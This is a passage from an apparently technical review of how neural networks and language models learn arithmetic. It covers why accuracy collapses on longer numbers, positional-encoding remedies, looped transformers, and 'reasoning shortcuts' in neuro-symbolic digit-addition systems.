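How steeply accuracy falls as steps are added can rule out some explanations. Dziri describes accuracy dropping from 80% to almost zero with two or three extra steps, and infers that the models had learned patterns at particular levels instead of the underlying algorithm. A constant error rate per step can't cause such a drop, since a learner that solves 80% of ten-step problems should still solve about 75% of thirteen-step problems. Something besides the number of steps must therefore change, though not necessarily what Dziri proposes.

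Scores alone don't show what changes as problems get harder. Sun and colleagues examined the written working behind wrong answers to matrix problems by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025. At level 1, about 65% of the text was calculation. By level 7 this had fallen below 40%, and guesses about the answer had replaced much of the lost calculation. The remaining calculations were more accurate than at the lower levels, so the model was failing at least partly because it calculated less.

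### Difficulty for people and for networks

Most of these measures are based on how people do arithmetic. Load, for example, approximates the work in long multiplication. Different problems may be hard for a network that uses another method. Saxton and colleagues' networks could add long rows of varied numbers but could not add seven 1s together. In the nine-feature study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 300 copies of the same number, apparently by counting them and multiplying, while Meta's Llama 3 8B began to fail at 25 copies.

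The order of difficulty can change with the training method, even for the same network. When Park and colleagues trained a model with worked solutions instead of reinforcement learning, it mastered the shapes of expression in a different order. Difficulty therefore depends on the learner and its training as well as the problem.

Few studies compare people and networks directly. Patil and colleagues cite research in which students got 40–60% of logarithm problems wrong, whereas a small Qwen model got all of its problems right. But they suspect that the model had memorised standard results such as ln(1) = 0, which students also tend to know, so the gap may come from the choice of questions.

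A difficulty scale can still be useful when different problems are hard for people and for networks, because the number of digits in a problem is the same whoever solves it. A teacher can usually assume that a pupil who multiplies four-digit numbers correctly can also multiply two-digit ones, but a tester can't assume this of a network and has to check the easy levels too.

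## Why accuracy falls on longer numbers

Adding two 40-digit numbers takes ten times as many steps as adding two 4-digit numbers and requires no new rules. But most networks trained on short sums get long ones wrong. One explanation is that they learned a method that only works at the lengths they were trained on. Another is that they can add but can't match up the digits that belong in the same column, because written numbers don't mark each digit's place value. Or they may have learned the whole procedure but occasionally get a step wrong, which is more likely to happen in a longer sum.

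All three explanations predict lower scores on longer numbers, and more than one may be true of the same network. But they predict different patterns of decline and imply different remedies.

### Slips and cliffs

Slips are the easiest to test for, because they should add up in a predictable way. Suppose that adding two *n*-digit numbers takes *n* steps, one for each column, and that a learner gets each step right with probability *p*. If *p* is the same for every step and every length, the slips are independent, and any slip spoils the answer, then the chance of a correct answer is

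accuracy = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

A learner that gets 99% of columns right should score about 95% on 5-digit sums, 82% on 20-digit sums and 67% on 40-digit sums. The decline is gradual, with no sudden drop at the longest length in the training data.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, found a much sharper drop. They gave several small and medium-sized language models extra training on 50,000 sums each, then tested them on slightly longer numbers. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

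| Model | Longest training numbers | Within that range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

A constant rate of slips can't explain these sudden drops in accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 94.4% on numbers of up to 15 digits. If it had kept making slips at the same rate, it would still have scored roughly 90% on numbers of 16 or 17 digits, but it scored 0.1%.

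Networks can also fail on long numbers even when the task needs very little calculation. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), a transformer learned up to 16 number tasks at once. One task was to give the next whole number, which usually means copying every digit except the last. The transformer mostly did this well at the lengths it trained on, but scored zero on numbers of seven to ten digits, whatever other tasks it learned. It also scored zero at those lengths on addition, subtraction and multiplication.

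Accuracy can also fall on numbers shorter than the longest ones in training. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, a network trained on a range of lengths with one left out struggled with the missing length. Lee and colleagues concluded that the network had done more than memorise sums, but that it had learned a mapping tied to particular lengths rather than a flexible algorithm.

### How the layout hides place value

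A sudden drop in accuracy rules out occasional slips as the main cause, but it doesn't show that a network can't add. In 653 + 49, the 6 and the 4 both come first, but the 6 stands for 600 and the 4 for 40. To find which digits to add together, a reader has to count back from the end of each number. People avoid this by writing one number under the other. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues suggested in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) that lining up the digits is a bigger obstacle for transformers than the addition itself.

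Longer sums are also harder because a language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to start with the digit that depends on all the others. For example, 653 + 49 is 702, but 650 + 49 is 699, so changing a single units digit changes the first digit of the answer. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between the direction carries travel and the direction the model writes.

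Researchers have tried several ways of rewriting the problem to remove these obstacles. The table shows each of them on the same sum.

| Format | 653 + 49 = 702 as the network receives it | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 653+49=702 | Nothing |
| Reversed answer | 653+49=207 | Working out carries in order |
| Scratchpad | 653+49, then A->2, C->1; A->0, C->1; A->7, C->0; 702 | Keeping track of carries |
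| Index hints | a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=a0b7c0d2 | Matching digits, by letter |
| Abacus embeddings | 356+94=207, with positions 123, 12 and 123 | Matching digits, by position number |
| Position coupling | 653+049=2070, with positions 678, 678 and 8765 | Matching digits, by position number |

With a *reversed answer*, the network starts with the units digit, which requires only 3 + 9 = 12. The next digit requires 5 + 4 plus the carry, which the network can work out from the column it has just finished, without using any earlier columns.

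A *scratchpad* includes the carry (C in the table) as well as the answer digit (A) for each column. Lee and colleagues found that networks needed fewer examples to learn addition as the scratchpad became more detailed, but the networks still did poorly on numbers longer than those they had trained on.

The steps in a scratchpad also have to be small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that spelling out long division digit by digit, as part of staged training, raised a small transformer's accuracy from 4% to 60%. In long multiplication, the same kind of network got the individual products right but failed when it had to add as many as nine of them without a running total.

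McLeish and colleagues introduced *Abacus embeddings*, which change the positional encoding. They write every number backwards, so 653+49=702 becomes 356+94=207. A standard encoding would number these symbols from 1 to 10, putting the units digits, 3, 9 and 2, at positions 1, 5 and 8. Abacus embeddings restart the count at each number, so all three units digits get position 1, the tens digits get 2 and the hundreds digits get 3.

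*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) does much the same. It adds zeros to make the numbers equally long and reverses only the answer. In the example, the units digits 3, 9 and 2 share position 8, and the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 share position 7.

Long numbers would still have positions that short ones never reach. Both methods therefore start the count at a random point during training, so the digits of a three-digit number might be numbered 61, 62 and 63. McLeish and colleagues trained on numbers of up to 20 digits with starting points from 1 to 100, which covers positions up to about 120. They note that their method can't go beyond the positions it has seen, and the greatest length they report it generalising to is also 120 digits.

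### What the new layouts achieved

Before Abacus embeddings and position coupling, the best method for addition could handle numbers about two and a half times as long as those in training. It used *index hints*, which mark corresponding digits with the same letter. But the method was unreliable. According to McLeish and colleagues, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training data could take a network from near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums to 0% on 90-digit sums.

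With Abacus embeddings, networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. With position coupling, networks trained on numbers of up to 30 digits got more than 95% of 200-digit sums right in the median run, or about one wrong column in 3,900 if errors are independent. Cho and colleagues also proved that a single-layer transformer with position coupling can add extremely long numbers, so the design itself doesn't prevent accurate addition at these lengths.

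Two details make the 200-digit result less impressive. In each run, Cho and colleagues chose the version of the network that did best on a validation set of 200-digit sums, so they were selecting for performance at that length. Deeper networks also did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that the extra layers made it easier to learn a shortcut that works only at the training lengths. If so, showing a network where the columns are doesn't guarantee that it will learn the general rule.

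Networks trained on longer numbers stayed accurate on longer numbers. Those trained on up to 10 digits kept accuracy above 95% up to 70 digits, and those trained on up to 20 digits did so up to 135. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect this in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, where they found that lengthening the training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them.

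Barman and colleagues tried an Abacus-style encoding on Qwen3-0.6B, one of the models whose accuracy had dropped to zero. On numbers three or four digits longer than those in training, its accuracy rose from 0% to 34.2%. Since the encoding contains no information about how to add or carry, hidden place value must have caused at least part of the original failure. The gain is small compared with the earlier results, perhaps because McLeish and colleagues trained on 20 million sums, 400 times as many as Barman and colleagues used.

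The same researchers also tried giving Llama-3.2-1B better information about numbers by adding a numerical code for each one to its input and training it to track features such as digit positions and carries. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a quantity from a network's internal state, to look for the last digit of the sum just before the model began its answer. The probe found the digit 12.7% of the time after ordinary training, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, and 84.8% of the time after the new training. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 26.7% on numbers one or two digits longer than those in training, but only reached 0.1% on numbers three or four digits longer.

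The low figure for ordinary training may not indicate a weakness, because the model writes the leading digit first and doesn't yet need the last one. The high figure is more informative because it shows that a model can have the right digit available and still fail on longer sums. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't fully separate representing a long number from applying the rule to it.

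Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, suggest a cleaner way to make a similar separation. A longer problem contains both unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar distances between related symbols, so they kept the length fixed and changed only the distances. Their networks had to copy ten symbols after a delay, in sequences of 256 symbols. After training on delays of 15 to 25, the networks copied well within that range and worse outside it, although every position was familiar. Errors couldn't accumulate, because the scoring supplied the correct earlier symbols at each step. Networks with no positional encoding did better than those with either of two common kinds.

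Adding two numbers involves the same difficulty as copying. When both numbers have *n* digits, matching digits are *n* + 1 symbols apart. A network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits never has to look more than 21 symbols ahead to match them, so it could learn a rule for addition that is tied to the layout of short sums. In that case, "it learned no general rule" and "the format obscured place value" are two descriptions of the same failure.

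### How much of the concept the designers supply

Place value is part of what a written number means, so designers who give a network Abacus embeddings or position coupling supply part of the concept themselves. The network still has to learn what to do with each column. A pupil who adds on squared paper gets similar help but eventually learns to line up the digits without it. These networks never have to. Designers also need to know the method in advance to provide this help. Cho and colleagues had to work out a different set of matching positions for multiplication by a two-digit number.

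It also helps to use a *looped transformer*, which applies the same layers repeatedly and so can make more passes on a longer problem without new layers. When McLeish and colleagues combined loops with Abacus embeddings, accuracy on sums with longer numbers than those in training, up to 100 digits, rose from 92.9% to 99.1%.

Loops achieve much less when the network has no help lining up the digits. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped transformers with no positional encoding to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits. On numbers of 20 to 60 digits, their best method averaged 39.2% accuracy when the network set the number of loops, and 45.0% when the researchers used the correct answers to pick the best number.

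Some of Kuo and colleagues' looped networks did equally well on short sums, but their accuracy on long ones varied widely between training runs. They call this a selection problem because many procedures fit the short sums, only some extend to longer ones, and training doesn't reliably produce one that does. This supports the explanation that a network has learned no general rule, but it attributes the failure to training rather than to what the network could represent. Networks without loops have the same difficulty. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), transformers still don't reliably handle inputs many times longer than those in training, even with carefully tuned positional encodings.

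Other recent systems stay accurate on much longer numbers because their designers supply the individual steps. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, trained a small network to do sums on a grid. At each step, it reads one cell, writes a symbol there, and stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell. It learned from recordings of an expert program, which showed every symbol written and every move, but not the program's internal state. After training on 225 sums of at most three digits, its best version made no errors that the researchers could find on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, where their graphics card ran out of memory.

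A sum of that length takes about 12 million steps. Even one slip in a million steps would spoil nearly every answer, so the agent's correct answers show that a neural network can avoid such slips. However, Papazov and colleagues tested each length on only ten random pairs of numbers and the 100 pairs in which each number repeats a single digit. They included the repeated digits because an earlier network, the Neural GPU, had managed random binary sums of 2,000 digits but failed on some very regular sums with only a few digits. No general procedure can prove that such an agent is correct for every input, so they had to rely on tests.

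The network in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) reached a million binary digits after training on 16. It is a row of cells that each update repeatedly from their neighbours, using the same learned rule, until nothing changes. After every update, the network rounds each cell to the nearest allowed symbol, which removes small numerical errors before they build up. During training, it received the correct next state for each step. It had only 99 adjustable numbers and needed to learn only how one cell should change.

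*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026), a companion paper, describes five other networks given the same layout and the same one-step training. All five reached 100% on single steps in training but fell to 0% on longer numbers, when they had to repeat the step many times. Wei concludes that they had learned the step but couldn't repeat it stably. The step itself may be part of the problem, though, because Wei also says that what a transformer learns on small grids turns to noise on larger ones.

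Nesting also makes expressions longer. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that finds the innermost part of an expression by counting brackets, evaluates it and repeats. For ((2 + 3) × 4), it replaces (2 + 3) with 5, then replaces (5 × 4) with 0, because the task keeps only the last digit of each result. After training on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, it correctly answered every test problem with up to 30 levels.

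An ordinary looped transformer trained on the same bracketed expressions fell to between 10% and 23% accuracy at three levels, where guessing would give 10%, so the brackets alone didn't make the task easy. But Ito and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs a full set of brackets and doesn't directly support long addition with carrying. Its perfect score was on deeper expressions, not longer numbers.

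| System | Training problems | Longest or deepest success | Supplied by the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLeish and colleagues | Up to 20 digits | Up to 99% at 100 digits | Matching digits |
| Cho and colleagues | Up to 30 digits | Over 95% at 200 digits | Matching digits |
| Kuo and colleagues | Under 20 binary digits | At least 90% at 30 digits | Repetition |
| Papazov and colleagues | Up to 3 digits | No errors found at 2,450 digits | An expert's visible steps |
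| Wei, addition | 16 binary digits | No errors found at 1,000,000 digits | Each correct step, and repetition |
| Ito and colleagues | 1–2 levels of brackets | No errors found at 30 levels | Brackets, and the order of evaluation |

The results aren't strictly comparable, but systems that are given more of the procedure generally work on longer numbers. Wei's network learned the rule for one binary column, which has only eight cases because the two digits and the carry are each 0 or 1. The system's design guarantees that it applies this rule the same way in every column and continues until the sum is finished. A correct million-digit sum is therefore evidence that the network learned the eight cases exactly, but not that it discovered that all columns follow the same rule. The sharp drops in accuracy suggest that ordinary networks fail to learn this.

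### Giving a model the rule

Barman and colleagues also tested what happens when a model doesn't have to discover the rule. Their prompt described a procedure for adding two numbers, A and B, with a carry C and a string of output digits O:

1. Add the last digit of A, the last digit of B, and C.
2. Put the last digit of the result at the front of O, and keep the carry.
3. Remove the last digits of A and B, then repeat until nothing is left of either.

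For 95 + 17, the first step gives 5 + 7 = 12. The output O becomes 2, the carry C becomes 1, and A and B keep the remaining digits, 9 and 1. The next step gives 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so O becomes 12 and C stays 1. No digits are left to add, so the final carry goes in front of O and the answer is 112. The models had to write out A, B, C and O at every step and then state the sum.

This procedure has one step per digit, so the slip formula applies. If a model gets 90% of 5-digit sums right, then *p*⁵ = 0.90. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many steps, so the predicted accuracy is *p*³⁵ = (*p*⁵)⁷ = 0.90⁷, or about 48%. The predictions in the table are calculated from the published 5-digit scores and don't appear in the paper. They assume that slips are independent, equally likely at every step and length, and never corrected.

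| Model | Actual, 5 digits | Predicted, 35 digits | Actual, 35 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 48% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 25% | 0% |

Each score comes from only 100 problems, so the predictions are rough. Qwen's 5-digit score fits a true accuracy anywhere from 83% to 94%, which gives predictions from about 26% to 67%. Its 39% is consistent with a constant rate of slips, and so is its 28% at 50 digits, where the formula predicts 35%. Llama's result is not consistent with a constant rate, because even if its true 5-digit accuracy were only 73%, it should have got about 11 of the 100 long sums right, and it got none.

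Llama could still have been slipping when it copied digits. At every step, the model has to copy out what is left of both numbers and the answer so far. Longer sums have more steps and more digits to copy at each one, so a 35-digit sum involves about 42 times as much copying as a 5-digit sum. If each copied digit carried the same small risk of error, Llama's predicted score would be 0.82⁴², which is well below 1%. The same assumption predicts about 1% for Qwen, far below its actual score. How well the slip formula predicts scores therefore depends on what the tester counts as a step.

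Qwen's written steps show that even a good fit can mislead. Qwen got 90 five-digit sums right but followed the rule throughout in only 24 of them. One sentence in the paper's appendix seems to say that it did so in none of them, even under looser scoring. Over all lengths, Qwen almost always removed the last digits of A and B correctly, but it wrote the correct new carry in only 49.4% of steps, no better than always writing the same carry. It wrote the correct new output digit in only 14.2% of steps.

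Only 28 of Qwen's 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, for example, it put a 0 at the front of O at every step and then gave the correct sum, 96,460. It must have worked out most answers in some other way, so its scores are weak evidence of how reliably it carries out the rule.

The recursive prompt still helped, even though Qwen didn't follow the rule. At 35 digits, Qwen scored 39% with this prompt, 26% when it answered directly and 14% when it planned and worked through the sum in its own way. One possible reason is that it did the digit removal so well. Each time it wrote A and B without their last digits, the next two digits to add were at the ends of the two numbers, which may have helped it line up the columns.

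Both models are old, and the researchers turned off Qwen's longer "thinking" mode, so the figures don't show how well current models add. These figures are still useful for distinguishing between the explanations.

### Does one mistake prove that the rule is missing?

Wei's view of errors is stricter than the one behind the slip formula. Addition has no exceptions, so on this view a model that scores 95% has learned some statistical pattern that usually gives the same answers, instead of coming close to learning addition. Wei points out that a child who understands addition doesn't sometimes answer that 2 + 2 is 5.

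If a network always gives the same output for the same input, a single wrong answer does show that it doesn't compute addition correctly on every input. But Wei goes further and concludes that the network hasn't learned the rule at all. The comparison with a child works only for very short sums. Someone who gets 99.9% of columns right would get about 97% of 35-digit sums right but only 37% of 1,000-digit sums, so by Wei's standard they don't understand addition.

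The Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine got some of HINT's products wrong even though its multiplication program was correct, because the program hit a preset limit on how often it could call itself.

Barman and colleagues, who are also sceptical that models learn rules from examples, set a more reasonable standard. They expect a learner that has the rule to extend it to longer numbers, or to get worse gradually because of limits on things like memory and numerical precision. They count a sudden drop in accuracy as evidence that the learner doesn't have the rule.

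A high score on long random sums can be misleading too. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens in one column in ten, so long runs of such columns are rare. A learner could check only the four columns to the right for an incoming carry, and assume there was none if all four added up to 9. It would still get about 99% of random 200-digit sums right, but it would always get 99,999 + 1 wrong.

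In Wei's tests, random sums of a million binary digits settled within 22 updates because no carry had to travel far. Adding 1 to a row of a million 1s took 1,000,001 updates. Wei's system passed both tests, but the second is much better evidence that it had the rule.

The pattern of errors can therefore be more informative than their number. Slips should be scattered across columns, while a missing rule should produce the same kind of mistake repeatedly, as in the networks whose last errors Shintani traced almost entirely to the tens digit. Repeating a failed problem won't always distinguish a slip from a missing rule, because many networks give the same answer every time. A tester could instead swap the two numbers, which changes the input but not the sum. A learner that had slipped would probably get the new version right, but one that couldn't pass a carry through five columns would fail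 again.

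## Right answers reached with wrong concepts

A learner that answers every problem correctly may still have the wrong idea of what the symbols mean, because two errors in one problem can cancel out. For example, a learner that reads both a handwritten 3 and 5 as a 4 still gets 3 + 5 right.

A learner takes a *reasoning shortcut* when it reaches correct answers while assigning the wrong meanings to the symbols. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo et al., 2023) studied such shortcuts in systems like DeepProbLog, where a neural network reads the digits and a program written by the designers adds them. Training checks only the sum, so it doesn't penalise misreadings that cancel out.

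### Four sums and six readings

One example uses four sums of handwritten digits: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. Suppose the network classifies 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7. The program then computes 1 + 5 = 6, 5 + 5 = 10, 3 + 7 = 10 and 5 + 7 = 12, so all four answers are correct. But for 0 + 2 it computes 1 + 3 and gets 4 instead of 2.

To find every reading that fits the four sums, write *r*(0) for the value the network gives to a handwritten 0, and so on. The sums provide four equations for five unknowns, so one value is free. If *r*(0) = *t*, the others follow in turn:

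- *r*(6) = 6 − *r*(0) = 6 − *t*
- *r*(4) = 10 − *r*(6) = 4 + *t*
- *r*(8) = 12 − *r*(4) = 8 − *t*
- *r*(2) = 10 − *r*(8) = 2 + *t*

Every value must be a digit from 0 to 9. A negative *t* would make *r*(0) negative, and a *t* above 5 would make *r*(4) exceed 9, so six readings remain.

| *t* | 0 read as | 2 read as | 4 read as | 6 read as | 8 read as | Answer to 0 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
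| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

The ambiguity arises because each training sum adds one of the digits 0, 2 and 4 to one of the digits 6 and 8. Raising the values of 0, 2 and 4 by some amount and lowering those of 6 and 8 by the same amount leaves every sum unchanged. More sums of this kind, such as 0 + 8 or 2 + 6, would therefore not resolve the ambiguity.

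A sum of two digits from the same group would rule out every value of *t* except 0, because their errors add up instead of cancelling. For example, 0 + 2 = 2 requires *t* + (2 + *t*) = 2, so *t* must be 0. The sums 2 + 4, 6 + 8 and 4 + 4 would also work.

The networks often learned the last reading in the table (*t* = 5). Marconato and colleagues suggest this is because a handwritten 4 looks like a 9. Once the network reads 4 as 9, the four sums force all the other misreadings.

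They then trained networks on the four sums, followed by all sums of two odd digits, and tested them on new combinations such as an odd digit plus an even one. They reused some of the earlier examples in later training so that the networks wouldn't forget them. The table compares two training methods, both using the correct digits for 10% of the training examples as well.

| Training method | Sums of the trained kinds | Digits | New combinations |
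|---|---|---|---|
| Practise old answers (DER++) | 82.1% | 49.4% | 5.0% |
| Practise old answers and old digit readings (COOL) | 70.7% | 80.2% | 57.1% |

The first method scores better in the first column, but its other two scores are close to what the *t* = 5 reading predicts. That reading is wrong for all five even digits, so a network that uses it for them and reads the odd digits correctly gets half the digits right. Of the 36 new combinations (ignoring order), the network gets only 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 right, or about 6%.

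Both methods used the same labelled digits, so labels alone didn't prevent the shortcut. With the first method, the network could learn good readings for one set of sums and lose them while training on the next. Marconato and colleagues' method, COOL, also penalises changes to the earlier readings.

### When answers identify the concepts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this reasoning into a general count. Let *g* stand for the true symbols in a problem, *β*(*g*) for the answer that the rules give, and *α* for a way of reading the symbols, which may be wrong. A reading fits the training data if

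*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every training problem *g*.

The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that fit, minus one for the correct reading. The four sums have six readings and so five shortcuts. (The paper's appendix counts seven readings, but only six satisfy the equations.)

Final answers are enough to identify the concepts when only one way of reading the symbols gets every training problem right. If a second reading also works, adding more examples of the same problems won't distinguish the two.

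*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the conditions for this guarantee. Each image must show its symbols unambiguously, each combination of symbols must have one answer, and the reasoning component must not allow the network to do as well by splitting probability between readings that give different answers as by choosing one. The guarantee also assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data.

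For limited data, the review describes a weaker guarantee. It covers networks that process each symbol separately, on tasks where repeating a symbol gives a different answer for each symbol, as 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 do. For sums of two digits, the error rate on digits is then at most roughly proportional to the square root of the error rate on sums, so a network with a very low error rate on sums can still have a noticeably higher one on digits.

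The full MNIST-Add dataset, which contains sums of every pair of handwritten digits, meets the condition. If a network reads each image separately by the same rule, its reading *r*(*d*) of each digit *d* must satisfy *r*(*d*) + *r*(*d*) = 2*d*. This gives *r*(*d*) = *d*, so the ten sums of a digit with itself are enough to rule out all shortcuts.

The kinds of pairs matter more than their number. If a tester kept only the 50 pairs that combine an even digit with an odd one, a network could get every sum right while misreading all ten digits. It could read each even digit as one more than it is and each odd digit as one less, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 0, and so on.

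Even the full dataset has shortcuts if the network processes both images together, because it can then read a digit differently depending on its partner. Five ordered pairs of digits add up to 4, and the network could read each of them as any of the five without changing the sum, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to read the pairs for that answer alone. Over all the answers, the formula in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ ways.

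Marconato and colleagues tested this on networks that had fitted the full dataset almost perfectly. Depending on the type of system, 83% to 100% of the networks that processed both images together had learned a shortcut, compared with none of those that processed the images separately.

### Answer scores and digit scores

The same paper measured how much the two kinds of score can differ on reduced datasets. One dataset, MNIST-EvenOdd, contains only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The other contains three pairs: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The networks learned to give the sum of each pair, the product, or both.

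The researchers compared DeepProbLog with two other systems. In one, the network predicts both the digits and the answer, and a penalty called the semantic loss discourages combinations that break the rules. The other, Logic Tensor Networks, replaces true and false with degrees of truth. All three process each image separately.

Each cell in the table gives the score for answers, then the score for digits. Both are F1 scores, with a maximum of 100. An F1 score falls when a network misses examples of a digit or labels other digits as that one.

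| Training problems | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, sums | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Three pairs, sums | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Three pairs, products | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Three pairs, sums and products | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

With the semantic loss, the network got nearly all the sums right but almost none of the digits. The score for three pairs is so low because the sums 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4 allow only one wrong reading, which gets every digit wrong by taking 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4.

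The products provide no information about the 2 in 0 × 2, because 0 times any digit is 0. The semantic-loss and Logic Tensor Networks systems never read the 2 correctly.

Training on sums and products together rules out wrong readings that either allows alone. A model that reads 1 as 0 and 3 as 4 still gets the right answer for 1 + 3, but it gets 0 for 1 × 3 instead of 3. The product 0 × 2 = 0 leaves the value of the 2 open, and the sum 0 + 2 = 2 then determines it.

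However, learning both sums and products doesn't always rule out shortcuts. Together they determine which two numbers are in a pair, but not which image shows which number. In the 2026 review's example, the only pairs are 4 and 5, and 3 and 2. A network could swap 4 and 5 and still get the right sum, 9, and product, 20, so the review wrongly concludes that learning both operations removes every shortcut. The experiment with three pairs avoided this problem because its pairs overlap, so a network that swapped 0 and 1 in the first pair would get the other two wrong.

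Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) released rsbench to make such tests easier to run, describing it in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. It has eight tasks covering arithmetic, logic and driving, and most come with a program that generates new problems, including out-of-distribution ones. In one task, MNMath, a model must give the results of several equations at once. The suite also measures how well a model has learned the concepts, and can test ordinary neural networks by extracting concepts from their internal states. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that learning good concepts is far from solved for both neuro-symbolic and purely neural models.

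Another part of rsbench, countrss, estimates the number of shortcuts before any training. It translates the task into a logical formula with one solution for each reading that fits, then uses an existing solver to approximately count the solutions. A designer can therefore check a dataset for shortcuts before using it to test a learner.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. Labelling the 4s in the four-sum example would fix *t* at 0 and so identify all five digits. For MNIST-EvenOdd, labels for 4 and 9 should be enough to identify all ten.

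In the experiments, labels for 4 and 9 alone did little. The digit score stayed at 0.1 for DeepProbLog and 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks, and reached 21.5 with the semantic loss. This may be partly because the researchers prioritized the answer score when choosing training settings. For Logic Tensor Networks, they gave the labels very little weight because the labels interfered with the rest of the training.

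Labels can also lower the answer score. In one dataset of road scenes, a network can confuse pedestrians with red lights because a car must stop for both. Labelling the concepts in this dataset raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its answer score from 71.4 to 68.2. Another drawback is that people have to supply the labels. The 2026 review suggests using large pretrained models to do this more cheaply, but warns that they make mistakes even on basic concepts.

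*Reconstruction* needs no labels. A second network is trained to redraw each image from the first network's reading, which discourages reading two different digits as the same value. This rules out the readings with *t* = 1 (where 4 and 6 both become 5), 2, 3 and 4, but not the reading with *t* = 5, which gives each digit its own value. On MNIST-EvenOdd, reconstruction alone never raised the digit score above 0.1. The method also requires an additional network and works poorly on complicated scenes.

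Another method, *entropy maximisation*, encourages the network to use all ten digit values equally often. It is easy to apply but doesn't guarantee that the network learns the right concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, a network could classify 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. It would use each value for exactly one digit and still get every sum right.

Combining labels, reconstruction and entropy maximisation worked better for some systems. The digit score rose to 96.2 for DeepProbLog and 98.5 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 47.2 for the system using the semantic loss. Marconato and colleagues think that system benefits less because it has an extra neural layer between its digits and its answers, which gives it more freedom.

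Training on a second task, such as multiplication, requires another set of answers, and the task must remove the right ambiguities. Reading each image separately is easy in MNIST-Add because the digits are already in separate images. In a crowded scene, another system must first find the objects, and it may make mistakes. Designers can sometimes add rules to exclude wrong readings, but adding rules to addition would change what it means.

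A tester might instead let the network choose its own values and rename them afterwards. This would work for the reading with *t* = 5, because each value corresponds to one digit, but not for the one with *t* = 1, because the tester couldn't tell whether a 5 stood for a 4 or a 6.

If no remedy is practical, comparing several networks can still show which concepts are uncertain. A method called bears trains five to ten networks to reach correct answers through different readings of the digits. The digits they disagree on are suspect, so a person can label those first. Comparing several networks without training them to differ is a weaker check, because they may all make the same mistake. For example, they could all learn the same shortcut because 4 and 9 look alike.

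### What a small network learned instead of a table

In these experiments, researchers could compare each digit with the network's reading of it. A transformer trained directly on arithmetic has no separate reading to check, so researchers have to work out its method from its internal calculations.

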